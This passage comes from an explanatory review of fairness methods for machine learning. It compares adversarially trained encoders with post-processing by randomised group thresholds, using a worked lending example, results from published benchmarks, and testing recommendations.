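The trade-off may be abrupt instead of gradual, and a simple calculation suggests why. Training tends to keep a feature as long as its value for prediction exceeds λ times its value to the adversary. If the features that predict the label also reveal the group to a similar degree, training tends to drop them all at about the same λ. A designer who tests only a few values may then find that one has no effect and the next ruins the model's predictions.

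### Can a new adversary recover the group?

An encoder learns to defeat the adversary it trains against, which may be weak. Suppose an encoding is a single number. Among people who would repay, everyone in the first group gets 0, and people in the second group get −1 or +1 with equal probability. An adversary that only multiplies this number by a weight and applies a sigmoid can do no better than a constant prediction, because the second group lies equally on both sides of the first. Training against it therefore doesn't push the encoder to change the encoding. But a new network with a hidden layer can learn to identify everyone's group from the number's absolute value.

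Researchers call a network trained in this way on a frozen encoding a probe. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* points out that controlling fairness against one adversary does not guarantee fairness against another. Balunović and colleagues measured one such case in their test of LAFTR, described earlier.

In the CI-MNIST setting where colour and label were independent, Reddy and colleagues' probe recovered the background colour with 100% accuracy from the encodings of both CFAIR and the equalised-odds version of LAFTR, compared with 91% for an ordinary fully connected network. Half the test images of each label were blue, so the probe would have been only 50% accurate on encodings that met the equalised-odds target.

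Yet the average equalised-odds gap of the classifiers trained with these encoders was only 2 points. The classifiers ignored the colour, but a malicious vendor could use it. However, the tables give the best result over several fairness weights. If "best" means the highest accuracy for the probe, the 100% may come from a setting with a weak adversary.

A probe can also make an encoding look safer than it is. On Adult, when the unprivileged group made up only 1% or 10% of the training data, most of Reddy and colleagues' probes identified the group correctly 51% to 54% of the time. But they trained the probes on the same unbalanced data, where always guessing the larger group is right 99% or 90% of the time. A probe that does this scores 50% on a balanced test set, whatever the encoding reveals.

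### Post-processing with randomised thresholds

Hardt and colleagues' alternative leaves the trained score unchanged and chooses a decision rule for each group. Suppose the lender's score has three values, with these invented results for 100 applicants from each group.

| Score | Would repay, A = 0 | Would default, A = 0 | Would repay, A = 1 | Would default, A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
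| Medium | 15 | 10 | 6 | 24 |
| Low | 5 | 35 | 4 | 48 |

A strict rule approves only High scores, and a lenient one also approves Medium scores. In the first group, the strict rule has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%, and the lenient rule has rates of 90% and 30%. In the second group, the rates are 50% and 10% for the strict rule, and 80% and 40% for the lenient one.

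If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and fairness does not matter, the lender should use the lenient rule for the first group (20 mistakes) and the strict rule for the second (18 mistakes). The true positive rates would then be 90% and 50%.

By randomising between two rules, the lender can reach any point on the straight line between their rates. Approving everyone and approving nobody are also rules, so each group's possible rates fill an area bounded by such lines. For equalised odds, the lender needs a point that lies in both areas. The score is less accurate for the second group, and in this example that group's area lies inside the first group's. The best common point is the one given by the second group's strict rule, with rates of 50% and 10%.

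The lender can reach that point for the first group by deliberately making less accurate decisions. For each applicant in the group, it applies the strict rule with probability 80%. Otherwise it ignores the score and approves the applicant with probability 10%. An applicant with a High score then has an 82% chance of approval, and everyone else in the group has a 2% chance. On average this approves 25 of the 50 people who would repay and 5 of the 50 who would default. Equalised odds holds, but the expected number of mistakes rises from 38 to 48, and all ten extra mistakes are in the first group.

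If the lender tolerates a gap of 10 percentage points in each rate, it can use the strict rule for both groups. It then makes 43 mistakes and needs no randomness.

No adversarial method could improve on post-processing if the score were ideal, meaning the true probability of repayment given everything the lender knows about an applicant, including A. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no classifier that uses the same information has a higher true positive rate in either group than a threshold on this score at the same false positive rate. Equalised odds requires the same two rates in both groups, and post-processing finds the best pair that both groups can reach. An encoder cannot add information, so no classifier built on an encoding can do better. If the score is imperfect, a network trained for fairness might happen to find a better one.

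Post-processing requires the lender to know A for every applicant when it makes the decision, and to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. It also corrects only one predictor. If the lender passes on the scores, a vendor who applies the lenient rule to everyone will have gaps of 10 points in both error rates. A data owner who sells to unknown vendors therefore cannot use post-processing in place of an encoder.

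### Testing post-processing against other methods

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models to test whether any method beats post-processing. Five of their six datasets came from recent US census surveys and covered between 0.6 and 2.3 million people each. The main experiments used race, with four groups, as the sensitive attribute. They combined five fairness methods with four kinds of model, such as neural networks and gradient-boosted trees, and trained each combination 50 times per dataset with different settings.

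Cruz and Hardt identified two faults in earlier comparisons. First, researchers usually ran post-processing for exact equality while allowing other methods some slack. They fixed this with a linear programme that finds the best randomised thresholds for any permitted gap. Second, the methods started from models of different quality. Cruz and Hardt corrected for this by taking each fair model and choosing new group thresholds for accuracy alone. This "unprocessing" shows how accurate the underlying scores are.

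Cruz and Hardt then picked the single model with the highest unprocessed accuracy and post-processed it for every permitted gap. At each gap, it matched or beat every other model, within 95% confidence intervals. On three of the five census datasets, the best scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods can help by producing better scores, perhaps because they use more computation. Training with one of these methods took about ten times as long as training the plain model.

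None of the five methods was adversarial, so the study is only indirect evidence about adversarial methods. Learning Fair Representations, the only one that learns representations, reached small gaps but lost a lot of accuracy. The data were all tabular, and boosted trees probably come close to the ideal score on such data. Cruz and Hardt leave images and text, where people most need learned encodings, to future work.

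### Encoders and thresholds on the same frontier

Matsui Smola and Smola did include an adversarial encoder in their comparison. They measured predictive signal as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, and unfairness as the selection gap plus the larger error-rate gap. The inequality discussed earlier implies that unfairness is at least the base-rate gap times the signal. Their experiments measure how close different methods come to this limit.

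A linear programme chooses a randomised threshold for each group to maximise signal within a given limit on unfairness. The problem is linear because the rates of a randomised rule are averages of the rates at each threshold. Each dataset was split ten times, and the rules were measured on people not used in fitting.

| | Adult | COMPAS | California census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | Men, women | Black, white | White, non-white |
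| Base-rate gap | 19.9 points | 13.2 points | 8.6 points |
| Best signal in the harder-to-predict group | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Best signal in the other group | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Unfairness on test data, as a multiple of the limit | 1.09 | 1.87 | 1.005 |

The last row is for rules that satisfied equalised odds exactly on the data used to fit them. On every dataset and split, these rules kept all the signal available in the harder-to-predict group. The same happens in the lender's example, where equalised odds removes none of the second group's signal.

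On the California data the programme reached the limit, and on Adult it came close. The COMPAS test set is too small to show whether it reached the limit there, since even a rule with 2.4 times the minimum unfairness would have passed the test. Matsui Smola and Smola disclose that they chose how to average the ten splits after seeing the results. With the other average, the departures from the limit on Adult and COMPAS become marginally significant (p = 0.045).

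They compared these rules with three kinds of encoder: Edwards and Storkey's adversarial encoder, a variational encoder that penalises differences between the groups' encodings, and the prototype-based encoder from Learning Fair Representations. Most of the classifiers built on these encodings fell well below the frontier. But these classifiers were logistic regressions with a fixed threshold of one half, whereas the linear programme could use a different threshold for each group.

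Matsui Smola and Smola applied the programme to scores built on the encodings. The best setting of each encoder kept at least 93% of the signal available from the original features, but the encodings may also have hidden little about the group at those settings.

The adversary in this comparison was not given the label, so its training targeted demographic parity. Its results therefore do not show how well a label-conditioned adversary would perform. As noted earlier, Zhang and colleagues' label-aware classifier for Adult came close to the limit, but that result comes from a single run.

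### What should a test of these methods include?

Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2025), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, warn that comparing methods in just one setting can favour some of them unfairly, because results depend on hyperparameters, random seeds and the choice of features. The problems in the studies above suggest some more specific requirements for an encoder that targets equalised odds:

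- The baselines should include an ordinary model, tuned as carefully as the encoder, and the same model after post-processing.
- The test should compare accuracy at equal gaps, over a fine range of adversary weights. Researchers should choose settings on validation data and report accuracy and both error-rate gaps for the same model.
- Each repetition should use a new data split and train a new encoder, not just a new classifier.
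- Several new probes, some larger than the training adversary and of a different design, should try to predict A among people with the same label. Both groups should count equally in training the probes and in scoring them.
- New classifiers on the frozen encoding should include some trained to discriminate, since the guarantee is supposed to cover them.
- The report should give the number of people in each combination of group and label, because the smallest of these limits how precisely anyone can measure a gap.

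The choice of dataset also matters. Cruz and Hardt excluded COMPAS because it has measurement bias and its features leak the label. Han, Chi and colleagues advise against using several popular datasets because ordinary models show little bias on them or gaps that vary widely between runs. On the German credit data, for example, the equalised-odds gap between the sexes was 14.5 ± 11.6 points.

### What the toolkits offer

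AIF360 and Fairlearn include adversarial training for a single predictor. Fairlearn's version can target demographic parity or equalised odds. Fairlearn also offers post-processing with group-specific thresholds through its Threshold Optimizer. Cruz and Hardt's package, error-parity, also allows approximate equality, within a chosen gap. For text, the fairlib toolkit's documentation page *Built-in Debiasing Methods* lists several adversarial methods, including Han, Baldwin and Cohn's label-conditioned one.

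A data owner who wants LAFTR or CFAIR will probably need research code, such as that released by Reddy and colleagues with their benchmark, because neither method is among the 20 implementations from five toolkits that *BiMi Sheets* examined. *BiMi Sheets* also found that readers need advanced knowledge of the field to work out from the documentation whether the adversarial methods in AIF360 and Fairlearn guarantee fairness.
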